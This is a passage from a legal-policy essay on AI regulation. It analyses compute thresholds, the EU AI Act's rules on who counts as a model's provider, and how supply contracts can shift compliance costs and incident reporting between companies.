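In the example of the 100 parcels, silence was informative because every customer had to deal with the carrier. Below a compute threshold, developers of dangerous and harmless models alike can say nothing. Suppose that 1,000 models fall below the threshold and five are dangerous. The regulator hears about none of them, so the chance that any one of them is dangerous is 0.5 percent, the same as before the law existed. These unreported models can include efficient ones like DeepSeek-V3, ones whose developers miscounted their compute, and ones whose developers should have notified the regulator but didn't.

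Even above the compute threshold, a provider that notifies the Commission without asking for an exception doesn't necessarily have a dangerous model. It may have decided that arguing for an exception would cost more than it could save.

The Commission can fill some of the gaps below the threshold by demanding the compute totals that most providers of closed general-purpose models have to record. It has also opened a whistleblower tool and a channel through which firms can report the developers whose models they build on. Both help only if someone notices a problem and is willing to report it.

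A legislature could make a developer's silence more informative by requiring every developer that trains a model with more than, say, 10^24 operations to declare whether the model has passed a short set of tests. The state would then notice a missing declaration, provided it had some other way to learn that the model existed. But this would be a reporting duty with a lower threshold, and developers would have to comply whether or not they wanted to escape a default rule.

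### Whose agreement would the line copy?

The other main approach to default rules is to choose what most parties would have agreed to. For a compute threshold, the natural parties are the developer and its customers. If a set of safety duties costs $5 million and customers would pay only $3 million for the extra reliability, the two sides would agree to do without the duties. But if the duties also prevent $50 million of expected harm to other people, dropping them saves the two sides $2 million and costs the public $50 million. A rule that copied their agreement would impose no duties, and like a contract to dump waste in a stream, it would be wrong because it ignores the harm to people outside the agreement.

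The theory could include everyone at risk in the imagined agreement, but they could never make such an agreement in practice, or opt out of one that the law had supplied. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants. If asking each of them to accept the risk of one model cost €1, the total would be €450 million, and a single refusal could block the deal.

The best reply is that the legislature bargains on behalf of developers and the public. Voters choose representatives, who hear from companies and from people worried about AI, then pass a law that is roughly what everyone would have agreed to if they could all have met. On this view, the threshold is a compromise in which developers accept duties for their largest models and the public accepts some risk from the rest.

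This is a respectable account of democratic lawmaking, but it gives up most of the appeal of a default. In contract law, a majoritarian default needs to suit only most people, because the others can replace it. A developer and the people at risk cannot replace a compute threshold, so the threshold has to suit the minority as well. The legislature has to compare the harm prevented with the cost of compliance, as with any mandatory rule, and asking what people would have agreed to adds little to that comparison.

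A legislature also represents only some of the people affected, because people outside its jurisdiction and people not yet born cannot vote for its members. California's lawmakers answer to Californians, for example, but an engineered disease would spread beyond the state.

The compromise may also reflect who took part in the negotiations. Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. In California, negotiators raised SB 53's revenue test fivefold and cut its maximum penalty by 90%. Ben-Shahar's theory, in which a court fills a gap in a contract with the term that the stronger party would have won, describes these negotiations better than the majoritarian theory does. But it justifies the outcome poorly, because the people at risk had hardly any bargaining power.

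### A supplier that stays out of Europe

In one situation, the EU does let a private choice determine who has the duties. Suppose an American developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and first supplies it to a software company in Canada. The Canadian company builds the model into a legal-research product, which it sells in Paris. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer then counts as having placed its model on the EU market and becomes the provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer.

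The result changes if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover distribution and use of the model there, including its use inside products meant for the EU. If the Canadian company sells its product in Paris anyway, the company becomes the model's provider. Because the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the company presumably takes on the systemic-risk duties too.

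This works much like a default rule in contract law. The developer has the duties unless it uses clear enough words, in which case they pass to the Canadian company, which at least learns of the risk before it enters the EU market. The requirement of clear words serves the same purpose as the American rule on excluding the promise of merchantability.

The two companies can also bargain. Suppose that complying would cost the developer $5 million and that ten foreign customers could each earn $1 million by selling in the EU. The developer can offer each customer an EU licence for $700,000. It collects $7 million and makes $2 million after paying for compliance, while each customer keeps $300,000. With only four such customers, it could collect at most $4 million, so the exclusion stays and the customers probably keep out of the EU.

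A problem arises if a customer sells in the EU even though the developer has excluded that market. A customer that can use the model only through the developer's servers cannot secure the model's parameters, and it may not know what the developer trained the model on. It would owe the Commission work that only the developer can do properly. The companies can influence who counts as the provider, but the guidelines ensure that there always is one.

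It is unclear how a developer should word an exclusion. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models withholds rights from people and companies based in the EU, but the restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models. An American company could therefore build such a product and sell it to Europeans. The licence does not seem to clearly exclude all use in the EU, so Meta might still count as the provider.

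A developer may also need to do more than write a clause. In another piece of guidance, the Commission notes that unauthorised downstream use should not by itself trigger obligations. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) asks what a provider must do to show that a use was unauthorised, since other guidance on the Act suggests that restrictions in the provider's terms of use may not be enough.

The exclusion is available only to a developer that first supplied its model outside the EU. A developer that makes its model available to a company in Munich is the provider, and a contract clause giving that role to the Munich company does not bind the Commission. Companies can still influence who counts as the provider by choosing how to organise the work. If a company hires a laboratory to develop a model and sells the model under its own name, the company is the provider. In a consortium, the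 coordinator is usually the provider, so the members can settle who has the duties by agreeing on who coordinates.

### What a supply contract can reallocate

Once the law has identified the provider, the provider and its customer can still decide by contract who pays. The customer can agree to cover part of the cost of testing, or the provider can include that cost in its price. They can also agree on who compensates the other if something goes wrong. The Commission's guidelines do not cover liability under other EU laws, so being the provider under the AI Act does not by itself determine who owes damages to an injured user.

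The duty to the regulator stays with the provider. At the 3 percent rate that Stan reports, the maximum fine for a provider with a global turnover of €2 billion is €60 million. If the Commission imposes that fine and the customer who promised to reimburse it is worth only €10 million, the provider still owes the full €60 million and can recover at most €10 million.

A court may not enforce even that much. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal refused to let the supermarket chain Safeway pass on a competition penalty to the directors and employees it blamed, because the penalty was Safeway's own responsibility. Courts in other countries may decide differently, but such a refusal makes sense because a company that can pass on every fine has less reason to obey the law.

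Contracts are most useful for passing information between companies. A start-up can ask its supplier to disclose the model's training compute, which it needs to apply the one-third rule for modified models. It can also ask for prompt warnings about serious incidents, which the Act does not require from providers of smaller general-purpose models. But a large developer may refuse, and a start-up with little bargaining power will probably have to accept the standard terms.

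Negotiating separately is also cumbersome when a product uses several models. CERRE (2025) argues that the Act assumes a fairly simple chain from model to product to user, while many companies now combine models and services from different suppliers. A start-up that uses four models would need four sets of promises about incidents, and it may not know which model caused a failure.

An ordinary default rule could help here. A legislature could provide that, unless the supply contract states otherwise, a model's provider must tell the companies that build on the model about a serious incident within, say, three days. The rule would probably suit most buyers and save them from negotiating the same clause in every contract. A provider that wanted to keep incidents to itself would have to say so in the contract, and the buyer could look for another provider. The legislature would still need a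 mandatory duty to report the incident to the regulator, since neither company has much reason to protect people who are not its customers.
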